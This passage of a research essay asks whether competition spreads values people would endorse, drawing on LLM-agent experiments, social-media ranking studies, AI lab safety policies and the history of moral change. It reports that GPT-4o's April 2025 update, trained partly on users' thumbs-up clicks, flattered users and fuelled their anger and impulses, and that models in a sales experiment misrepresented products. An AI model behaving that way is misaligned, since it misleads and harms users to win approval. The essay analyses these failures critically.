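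When eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive and a tenth of all moves went wrong at random, aggression won between 52 and 77 percent of the time. Winning this often doesn't show that selection favored aggression, because an attitude held by two-thirds of the agents would win 67 percent of the time by chance. Aggression won less often than that in nine of the twelve combinations.

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the company behind a model is the best predictor of the outcome, but the prompt may matter as much. With an aggressive majority and no random errors, the gap between the highest and lowest average win rates for aggression was about 21 percentage points across models and about 28 across prompt styles.

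Large groups are less favourable to cooperation. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each chose one of three models and told it to act either selfishly or for the collective. The agents played three games, including one about contributing to a public good and one about sharing a resource that regrows. Users tended to copy the choices of others who earned more.

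In groups of 64, the total payoff in the public-good game ended at 4 percent of the way from the worst possible to the best, and only 11 percent of users still chose the collective instruction. In groups of four, the figures were 65 and 40 percent. This is partly because the game doubles each contribution and divides it equally, so a player who contributes 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn enough for others to copy them. Players in a group can't retaliate against a particular cheat either, because they see only how many others cooperated.

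Earlier results depended heavily on the model. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2025) had agents donate resources to one another over ten generations, with new agents learning from the strategies of survivors. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, donations grew among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably grow with Gemini 1.5, and shrank with GPT-4o. Results also varied between runs of the same model. The prompt tells agents that the best-performing half will survive, so they may have cooperated in order to survive. The experiment also lacked a control, such as removing agents at random, so it's unclear how much the agents' own revisions contributed.

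Other experiments suggest conditions that help or harm cooperation:

- Rivalry between groups. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), cooperation was highest when agents met repeatedly within a group and their group also competed with others. Competition can backfire, however: *The Energy Society* (2026) describes work by Ma and colleagues in which pressure to survive made debating agents too competitive and worse at their task.
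- Punishment. In the very small populations of *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), defectors took over by the second round unless others could punish them. Punishment can enforce bad customs as well as good ones, as in Alexander's country of electric shocks.
- Scarcity. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), altruistic groups did best in a harsh environment, while groups that included selfish agents did better in a rich one.
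- Penalties for harm. *MemeEconomy* (2026) describes a tournament in which ten agents competed for karma, the points that posts earn on the forum site Reddit. The three agents that made the fewest harmful choices took the top three places. Content removals probably contributed, since the two most harmful agents had removal rates of 25 and 29 percent. The overall correlation between good conduct and success was 0.55, which would arise by chance about one time in ten with so few agents.

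Selection may not spread cooperation even when it benefits everyone. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), firms run by language models undercut each other until the market collapsed. A small model trained to keep prices stable prevented this, and its competitors benefited too. Lo and Zhao's reasoning implies that this shared benefit gives the stabilising model no advantage over its competitors. Cooperation between firms can also harm their customers, as when sellers agree to keep prices high.

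### What a better experiment would measure

To find out what selection does, an experiment should change which agents or outputs survive while keeping their instructions the same. Pilgrim and colleagues do this most clearly, since their agents start from one prompt and know nothing about the market. Tewolde and colleagues also give every model the same goal and compare the population before and after selection, although the models know the rules and can plan around them. Willis and colleagues and Zúñiga Bolívar instead tell agents to be selfish or cooperative and observe which instruction spreads. Their results show which attitudes succeed in a given game, but not whether competition would make an agent selfish without being told to be.

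None of these experiments measures endorsement. El and Zou come closest, because their simulated customers give reasons for their choices, but the customers give them before they could have discovered any deception. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, a user who believes in acting for the collective may abandon the instruction to do so because a neighbour earned more, and the study does not examine whether the user has changed their mind or merely given in.

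A better version of El and Zou's sales experiment would use real customers, who would choose between two pitches. A month later, after using the product and reading an accurate description of it, they would say which pitch they would rather have seen. The researchers would train one copy of a model on the first choices, a second on the later ones, and a third on pitches picked at random, all with the same instructions. They would repeat this for several generations in several separate populations. A different group of customers would judge the results, so that no model could improve its score merely by adapting to its judges.

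The experiment would need about 6,700 pitches per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in misrepresentation as small as Qwen's, from 0.91 to 1.43 percent, even if every pitch were independent.

If only the first copy misrepresented products more, misrepresentation would have spread because it won sales, even though customers disapproved of it on reflection. If the second copy did so as often as the first and the third did not, either the customers didn't mind or a month wasn't long enough for them to notice. If all three changed by the same amount, the cause would probably be the training itself.

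## Evidence from released AI products and their developers

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT model trained partly on users' immediate reactions, then began withdrawing it four days later. The case resembles El and Zou's sales experiment, but with real users instead of simulated ones. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong.

### How a flattering model passed its tests

OpenAI updated the model, GPT-4o, by having it write responses to prompts, rating these with several reward signals, and making highly rated responses more likely. Ways of answering therefore competed, and the reward signals determined which ones became more common. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal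 based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other changes concerned fresher data and the model's memory of its users.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering one 0.4 higher. If user feedback has weight $w$ in the total and the primary signal has the rest, the candid answer leads by

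$$0.2(1-w) - 0.4w = 0.2 - 0.6w.$$

Raising $w$ from 0 to 0.2 leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.08. A second increase of the same size puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.04, so training then favours flattery. An engineer who tested either change alone would have seen no harm.

The new version generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests. OpenAI then gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback it had just used in training. If users click thumbs-up for flattery, training on those clicks produces a flattering model, which then looks like an improvement in the trial. OpenAI also looked at usage and side-by-side comparisons, but flattery could improve those results too.

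The only warning came from expert testers who had spent time talking to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for a while without adding a test for it to the release process. The company gave users' approval more weight than the testers' unease.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen problems and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Besides flattering people, the update had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

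In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In its second, it was more cautious about the cause and more specific about procedure. It said it would test for sycophancy before each release and block a release over its testers' doubts even when the numbers looked good. It also wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". Neither account gives the scores or the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much the new signal contributed.

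### What OpenAI had asked for

OpenAI could recognise the mistake partly because it had written down what it intended. Its Model Spec is a public document on how its models should behave, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a target for training and evaluation. The version in force that April, announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), included an instruction to the assistant not to be sycophantic. A later version (OpenAI, 2025) calls for "a trusted and firm sounding board" that is willing to challenge the user's thinking.

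So the update moved the model away from its developer's intended values while its measured success went up, as happened in some of Eicher's simulations. Stating the intended values doesn't help much until someone measures how closely the model follows them. OpenAI has since published tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, though it warns that the tests use few prompts for such a broad document and give only a rough picture.

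The episode is weaker evidence about competition between firms. Neither account mentions a rival, and a monopolist that trained on the same clicks could have made the same mistake. Selection took place inside one company, first among responses and then among versions of the model.

The episode also gives some support to Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestication, since OpenAI, like a breeder, noticed a bad trait and removed it within days. But this trait was conspicuous. If the update had made GPT-4o only slightly more flattering, the clicks would still have improved and the testers might not have noticed anything wrong. OpenAI said it went back to a version with "more balanced" responses, but that doesn't show how much flattery earlier rounds of training had already built in.

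### The model that users asked for back

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, without notice (Willison, 2025). Users complained at once, and *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported the model's return within days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first restored it for one tier of paying customers and said the company would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. By 12 August, all paying users had it, and he promised plenty of notice before any future removal. In a post quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, Altman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people's favourite features of GPT-4o mattered to them, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways".

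On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. This figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers, so most people could not have chosen it, and because a new model is usually the default. Also, 0.1 percent of the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in April 2025 would be half a million people.

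The #keep4o movement did not consider fifteen days ample notice, and its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision to retire GPT-4o a "calculated breach of trust". In *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*, Small (2026) reported a petition with over 21,000 signatures, a woman in tears over the loss of her AI husband, Barry, and several wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI that mentioned GPT-4o. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users tried to build their own versions of the model.

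Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. In October 2026, as the oldest version available there neared its shutdown date, a supporter asked OpenAI to publish the trained model without the data or methods behind it. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that he compared this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe. OpenAI has scheduled the last general-purpose versions of GPT-4o to shut down on 14 January 2027.

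These users are a difficult case for anyone who thinks that flattery only wins by exploiting a weakness. They still want the model after more than a year of thinking about it and reading the criticism. One of them wrote that this was not stubbornness, delusion or illness. If we judge a preference by whether people stand by it over time, theirs does fairly well. But they are also the people who remained after everyone who disliked GPT-4o had stopped using it, and attachment to a companion can last for years without being good for the person. They also don't all want flattery. OpenAI says that those who asked for the model back liked its warmth and used it to develop creative ideas, and a warm chatbot can still tell someone that a business plan is weak.

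GPT-4o's style also outlasted the model. OpenAI says that the feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm. A developer who looked only at which model survived would count GPT-4o as a failure, even though its most popular trait was still spreading. In Lo and Zhao's model, people restore the systems that helped them, whereas these users restored a system they liked, and whether it had helped them was disputed.

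Experiments can test whether the chatbot people prefer is also the one that helps them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. Those given the flattering chatbot became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. A company that followed such ratings would select for the chatbot that made people less willing to repair their relationships. Researchers would have to tell participants how the two chatbots differed and ask again to learn whether they would endorse that choice.

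### What readers click on and what they say they want

Social media companies have selected content by users' behaviour for much longer, and researchers have asked those users directly what they wanted. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied Twitter's ranking algorithm in February 2023. The algorithm predicted which tweets a user would reply to, share or linger over, and put those first. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

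The table gives the average difference between the algorithm's tweets and the most recent ones, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers normally vary):

| | Algorithm compared with most recent |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
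| Reader wants such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal trials had found that its ranking algorithm made people spend more time on the site. People said they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection for tweets in general, but preferred the unranked selection for political tweets. Engagement was therefore a tolerable proxy for their preferences on average, but a bad one for political tweets, where many people would most want it to be good.

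*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* offers a theory of why this happens. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) distinguishes content that keeps people hooked from content that takes a long time to deliver what they came for. Let $p$ be how hard the content is to stop consuming, $q$ how long it goes on offering something new, $\bar{v}$ the average value of an item, and $W$ the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The theory compares content by these measures of benefit and engagement:

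$$\text{benefit} = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \text{engagement} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A site with $\bar{v}=3$, $W=1$ and $q=0.5$ that nobody has trouble leaving ($p=0$) has a benefit of 4 and an engagement of 2. If the designers make it hard to stop, with $p=0.75$, benefit falls to 1 and engagement rises to 5. They could also reach an engagement of 5 by keeping $p$ at 0 and stretching the material out, with $q=0.8$ and $\bar{v}=1.5$, which gives a benefit of 2.5. The company can't tell from an engagement figure of 5 which of these two sites it has built.

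Asking people what they want also has problems. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by whether the user said they wanted them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same. A variant that broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets avoided much of this, but the researchers had added a value of their own. Users were also giving quick survey answers, and they might not want to hear only from their own side after informed reflection.

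In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) gave 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) a questionnaire covering 19 basic values and compared the answers with the posts each person saw. Posts from accounts people followed reflected their values, but the posts that the algorithm was more likely to promote tended to conflict with them.

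Epstein and colleagues trace this to replies. Most people liked and shared posts they agreed with, but they often replied to posts that annoyed them. Replies were only 6.8 percent of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but the algorithm seemed to learn more from them than from likes, so people who objected to posts were shown more like them. The effect was stronger for Democrats, and the researchers, writing in Fast Company Middle East, think this is because Democrats object more to the posts they reply to. The study was observational, so it can't exclude other explanations. But X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, agreed that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of such posts. He said that favouring friends' posts in that predictor had reduced the annoying ones by an order of magnitude.

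In an earlier experiment, reported in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people chose the values they wanted their feeds to favour. Ranking posts by those values produced an order that was uncorrelated with the engagement-based order.

These comparisons all treat what people say they want as a fixed standard, but a large trial gives reason to doubt this. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Those who switched to the algorithm used X more and moved towards more conservative political priorities. Nature Asia reports that those who switched away from it hardly changed. The algorithm had also led people to follow new accounts. So a developer who switched off the algorithm and then asked people about their values would get answers the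 algorithm had already helped to form.

Market pressure doesn't always favour engagement over stated wishes. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of experts from seven platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make users stay longer. They also cite a study in which showing people less political hostility did not reduce their likes and shares. Giving users what they say they want might therefore also be good for a platform's business in the long term.

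### Safety rules with an exception for rivals

Companies seldom say that they changed a product because of a competitor, but the two leading American AI developers account for competitors in their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the safeguards the company requires before it releases a model with dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI could lower its requirements if another developer released such a model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm the facts, say publicly that it was lowering them, and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

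The reasoning is about marginal risk. If a rival's model already brings a 10 percent chance of a disaster, and OpenAI's would independently bring 1 percent, releasing it raises the total by only 0.9 of a percentage point. If the rival's risk is 50 percent, it adds half a point. The higher the rival's risk, the less each further company adds. Yet ten companies that each accept 1 percent on these grounds together create a risk of nearly 10 percent.

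The last condition limits how far safety could fall. If every company had to stay safer than the one it was responding to, none could become less safe than the least careful developer, but they could all end up only slightly safer. Because the clause is a permission, it is evidence of what OpenAI thought it might have to do, not evidence that it had removed a safeguard.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a unilateral commitment from its original 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* to stop training more capable models if its safety measures had not kept up. Version 3.0 of the policy instead separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued in the new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared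 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that he saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

An observer who compared the two versions might conclude that Anthropic had come to value safety less. The company says it values safety as much as before but has changed its mind about what it would achieve by stopping while others continued. This explanation is coherent, since in the race models a careful leader can lose to a reckless follower. It is also convenient, because a company that simply wanted to go faster would have good reason to offer it too.

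Nobody can test this explanation by observing what Anthropic would have done without rivals. Other things also changed between 2023 and 2026. The company found it harder than it had expected to tell when a model had become dangerous, and governments did not pass the rules it had hoped its policy would encourage. The sample is also biased toward companies that gave in to pressure, because a company that loosens a rule has to explain itself, while one that keeps it has nothing to announce. The documents don't show how large the effect of competition is, but they do establish that people who write safety policies treat their rivals' conduct as a reason to change them. Such a policy therefore doesn't simply record how much risk its authors find acceptable.

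Better evidence would come from changes that affect some companies and not others. If a company released a dangerous model without safeguards, researchers could check whether its closest competitors loosened their rules more than developers in other markets did. They could also check whether those competitors restored their rules once the company added safeguards. Competitors should be willing to do so if competition was their real reason for loosening the rules, but would probably find another reason not to if it was an excuse.

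### A buyer that refused limits

Developers face pressure from governments as well as from rivals. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of defence work.

Courts have disagreed about the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence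 its own models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

This is selection among firms, because a large customer dropped a supplier over a trait and could choose another without it. The military's later choice of models would be poor evidence that their makers had no objection to these uses, since the one company known to have objected would be missing from the sample.

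But the pressure came from a government using legal powers, so it is a doubtful example of what markets reward. Anthropic also kept its limits after learning the consequences, and some consumers seem to have rewarded it for this. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store soon after the dispute became public, although publicity alone can increase downloads, and many of the new users may never have read the terms at issue.

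### Restraint and shared limits

Developers have sometimes given up sales for the sake of safety. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its new Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's skill at hacking, and had them use it to secure their own software. Two months later, it put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The delay meant lost sales, but it also gave important customers early access and advertised how capable the model was, so it doesn't show how much the company would give up for safety if it gained nothing in return. Lawsuits can also give companies a commercial reason to prevent harm, if they expect to have to pay for it.

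If companies loosen their rules only because of competition with one another, they should welcome limits that bind them all. A partial test came on 3 December 2026, when the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reported that minimum standards for internal controls would follow by 31 January 2027. Commitments shared by all six companies put none of them behind the others. However, the commitments are voluntary and leave out foreign developers. They also don't limit the pace of development, and in Gan's model a shared safety requirement did much less good than a shared limit on research.

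On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed something closer to a limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes their plan, in which laboratories would agree on successive limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

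Any such agreement needs a measure that every laboratory accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better predictor has a lower one. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model's answers.

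Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, presumably because trial-and-error training can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. The laboratories that gained ground would then be those whose progress the measure failed to detect.

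Kaplan's objection is sound whatever his motives, but he works for a competitor, and each laboratory benefits from a measure that leaves out its own strengths. An outsider can't yet tell whether the two companies disagree about how to slow down or about who should slow down more. A second proposal from Anthropic would help settle that question, particularly if it named a measure on which Anthropic was ahead and would have to stop first.

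## Evidence from the history of human values

Human societies have been competing for thousands of years, far longer than AI companies have. Over that time, most of the world has come to condemn slavery, torture and the subjection of women, which most earlier societies accepted. People may have changed their minds because they found good reasons to, or societies with the newer values may have grown richer, won more wars and spread those values. The direction of moral change is a guide to endorsed values only to the extent that reasons, rather than competition, produced it.

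### Energy and values

Morris (2015), in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, makes the case for competition. Morris, a historian, argues that the way a society gets its energy determines which values help it to survive. He sorts societies into three broad types, with roughly these features:

| | Energy per person per day | Deaths from violence | Usual attitude to hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 5,000 kcal | 10% | Oppose chiefs and large differences in wealth, accept some male dominance |
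| Farmers | 5,000 to 30,000 kcal | 5% | Accept kings, rich elites and strict male dominance |
| Fossil-fuel users | 120,000 kcal in rich countries | Under 1% | Oppose political and gender hierarchy, accept some differences in wealth |

Foragers can't accumulate much because they keep moving, and anyone who dislikes a would-be chief can leave. Farmers have to stay near their fields, and they produce more if they divide the work. A village that refused to obey anyone would be vulnerable to a neighboring kingdom that could raise a large army. Industry then changed which societies had the advantage. Factories and offices need educated workers who can move between jobs, and they need customers with money, so a country that keeps most of its people poor and ignorant wastes their talent.

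In this theory, people can adopt a useful value for reasons other than its usefulness. Farmers sincerely believed in obeying their superiors, and twentieth-century anthropologists met peasants who thought knowing one's place was part of being a good person.

Morris's evidence is much better for farming than for industry. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, and farming societies that had no contact with each other developed kings, forced labour and strict roles for women, so imitation can't explain the similarity. But the industrial revolution happened only once, in north-western Europe, and spread before any other region could have its own. Liberal values may have followed it because industry favours them, or because the same countries exported both. Morris cites a survey in which 98 percent of Britons and 78 percent of Iranians said gender equality was important,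 which fits either explanation. There is also little direct evidence of what most farmers believed. Even in classical Athens only about one person in ten could read, so the written record mostly gives the opinions of elites.

In *Fueling Value Change*, a review of the book, Ranalli (2016) adds that Morris leaves out herding peoples, whose warriors became the ruling class of many farming societies. These rulers were often much fonder of war and rank than the farmers under them. Ranalli also doubts that energy is the cause. Morris thinks trading cities such as Athens and Venice developed unusually modern values because trade brought them extra energy. Ranalli suggests instead that they developed these values because merchants need reliable law and room for individual ambition, whatever their energy supply. This seems more plausible, since the spices Venice traded would have supplied little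 energy.

Even if Morris is right about why values spread, he may be wrong about what follows from it. In *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self*, a reply printed with his book, the philosopher Korsgaard (2015) objects that the values people hold can differ from the values they ought to hold. Farmers may have accepted kings because kingdoms won, but that doesn't settle whether they should have. Ranalli similarly complains that Morris confuses the society best suited to win with the one people would want to belong to. Rome lasted for centuries, but someone who had to live in a farming society might reasonably prefer the Essenes, a small egalitarian Jewish sect.

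### Convergence as evidence of moral truth

The philosopher Michael Huemer draws a very different conclusion from much the same history. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he defends moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. He argues that liberal values have spread because they are correct. By liberal values he means the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to needless violence and coercion.

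Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Every country has outlawed slavery. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. Huemer argues that random cultural change would not move so many issues in the same direction, for centuries, in nearly every country. Explaining each change separately would require slavery to have become unprofitable, by coincidence, just as unrelated causes made women's suffrage popular and torture unpopular. He compares moral progress to science, where cultures began with very different accounts of how the Earth formed and came to agree as they learned more. In his view, moral reformers were less biased than their contemporaries and saw the truth earlier.

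In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Hopster (2019) replies that there is no coincidence to explain if the changes influenced one another and had common causes. For example, someone who had argued that no person may own another would find it hard to defend a husband's legal control over his wife. Hopster's other causes include upbringing, shared technology and trade, lessons from past disasters, and the need for norms that let large, connected societies cooperate. None of them requires moral truths that exist independently of people's minds.

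Hopster's explanation could defeat Huemer's realism and still leave liberal values well supported. Checking one's principles for consistency and learning from past disasters are forms of reflection, but adopting a norm because one's trading partners insist on it is not. Hopster therefore lists some causes that would lead people towards values they endorse and others that needn't, and the argument over realism doesn't establish how much each contributed.

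Hanson argues in *Testing Moral Progress* that rising wealth explains changes in values better than moral learning does. His main evidence, quoted in *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a dialogue on the blog Slate Star Codex, is that one of the two main ways in which national values differ correlates closely with national wealth. When a country's wealth jumps unusually, its values do too. It isn't obvious why a country would discover moral truths just as its wealth jumped.

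Huemer had already objected to this kind of theory on the grounds that the aristocrats of the past were rich and secure but not at all liberal. One possible answer, from Hanson's post, is that wealth can affect whole societies differently from individuals. For instance, rich people save more than their poorer neighbours, but rich societies don't save more than poor ones. If values work the same way, the values of a rich man in a poor society are weak evidence about what happens when everyone gets rich. Hanson also denies that opinions have clearly converged. They have changed, but he isn't sure that they vary less than they did thousands of years ago.

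However, wealth could have changed values by improving reflection, since it pays for schools and gives people time to read and argue. It could also have changed them without any reflection, by making harsh rules less necessary for survival. Hanson's correlation would look the same in both cases.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept that prevailing views have improved on many issues but doubt that we can infer much from this about the future. Modern values shaped the people who now judge them to be better, so the trend unsurprisingly looks like progress to them. If Germany had won the Second World War, or the Soviet Union the Cold War, both today's values and the people judging them might have been more authoritarian.

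Pressure can turn into sincere belief. The Mormon Church once endorsed polygamy, and the United States government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A survey today would show real conviction, which they might well keep after reflection, but it couldn't reveal that the change began with coercion. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues that people can come to agree through causes that have nothing to do with reasons, so a moral realist needs separate evidence that they agreed for the right reasons.

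### Why countries abolished slavery

In Britain, religious campaigners began to organise against the slave trade in the late eighteenth century. Britain had been one of the largest slave traders, but within about fifty years it was sending warships to stop other people's slave ships. This cost it a lot of money, so profit alone is a poor explanation for the change, and the campaigners' arguments probably mattered.

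Morris emphasises economics in explaining abolition. Once factories paid well enough to attract free workers, employers had less need of forced labour. Slaves also bought few manufactured goods, so factory owners came to see slavery as an obstacle, especially when their competitors used it. This would explain why abolition came with industry rather than a thousand years earlier, but not why slavery had mostly given way to serfdom in north-western Europe during the Middle Ages, or why Europeans then revived it on an enormous scale in the Americas. Ranalli sees slavery as a relationship of power that was never mainly an economic institution, since many farming societies did without it.

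War was the direct cause of abolition in the United States. According to Huemer, Abraham Lincoln fought to preserve the Union and issued the Emancipation Proclamation to help win the war. It raised the morale of Union troops and weakened the South by encouraging slaves to escape. The Union's victory then made it enforceable. Huemer accepts this explanation for the United States, but he thinks local accidents can't explain why every other country abolished slavery too.

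MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that many countries gave up slavery under pressure from Britain, which makes this less surprising. Suppose one of ten slaveholding countries abolishes slavery after a public debate, then uses its navy to make four others do the same. Someone who counted countries would find five moral conversions, though argument had produced only one. Applying the Price equation wouldn't correct the mistake, because when the population consists of countries, persuasion and coercion are both included in the transmission term.

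All three causes probably contributed. Moral argument best explains why Britain turned against a trade it had profited from, while British and Union power explains much of how far and how fast abolition spread. Economic change may explain why so few governments tried to bring slavery back. Historians could estimate how much each cause mattered by comparing places without industry that had contact with abolitionists to industrialising places that had little such contact. If slavery ended mainly where there was contact, ideas or pressure mattered more than economics.

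All three explanations are about why free people gave up slavery. Enslaved people didn't need persuading, and many of them escaped as soon as the war gave them a chance. When we say that a past society "accepted" slavery, we mostly mean that the free people whose opinions survive in writing accepted it. Some of the apparent change in values was therefore a change in whose values counted. The objections of the enslaved are better evidence of what people would endorse than the later trend is, because they don't depend on which side won.

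### When selection weakens

Hanson has more recently argued that selection among human cultures has become too weak. He says war drove most cultural evolution among farmers, and capitalism most of it in the early industrial era. Both were harsh, but under them cultures with harmful habits declined. Since about 1900, nations have put more limits on capitalism, and since the Second World War, fast-changing activist movements have gained control over both. People who are rich, healthy and at peace are also freer to return to attitudes closer to those of foragers.

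He expects this to let cultures drift into maladaptive values, which make them less likely to last. Closed groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish, might then replace the present civilisation. He would rather have capitalism run most things, for example by letting investors pay parents to raise children who will be profitable. He thinks something as unusual as open inquiry can last only as part of a package that helps its holders compete.

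In one respect, weaker selection makes it easier to learn what people endorse. If holding a value doesn't expose people to hunger or war, those who keep it are more likely to do so because they want to. But values can also drift through fashion and conformity, without anyone weighing reasons.

Hanson's account also conflicts with Morris's. Morris thinks liberal values spread because they made industrial societies stronger, whereas Hanson suspects that many recent values spread because nothing stopped them. Both explanations fit the trend so far, but industrial countries that reject liberal values should fall behind if Morris is right, while some groups that reject them should gain ground if Hanson is.

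Hanson adds that because our shared values are changing so fast, they are not precious enough to protect with a world government.

Even if human values are changing fast, it doesn't follow that they aren't worth protecting. People can have good reason to keep a recent value, as they did when opposition to slavery was new.

### The Darwinian Dilemma

In 2006, the philosopher Sharon Street posed what she called a Darwinian Dilemma for moral realists. Natural selection strongly influenced our basic evaluative tendencies, such as the tendency to care for our own children, and a realist has to say whether that influence had anything to do with moral truth. If it didn't, it would be remarkable luck for our tendencies to match the truth. If it did, our ancestors must have had more descendants because they could detect moral truths. A simpler explanation is that parents who cared for their children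 had more children who survived, which would have happened whether or not caring for them was objectively right.

We can explain why parental love was useful to our ancestors without mentioning whether it was right. Eyesight evolved too, but to explain why it was useful, we have to mention the real predators it helped them see. Street's argument rests on this difference and doesn't claim that beliefs with evolutionary causes are false.

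Huemer replies by conceding that evolution can explain illiberal attitudes, such as favouring one's own group, but he denies that it can explain liberal ones. If liberal values had always been adaptive, they should have evolved long ago. If they are not adaptive, selection can't explain their spread. If they became adaptive only recently, genes would have had to change within decades, but nobody thinks that American racists suddenly began having fewer children in the 1960s. Huemer thinks people learn moral truths through reason, as they learn mathematics.

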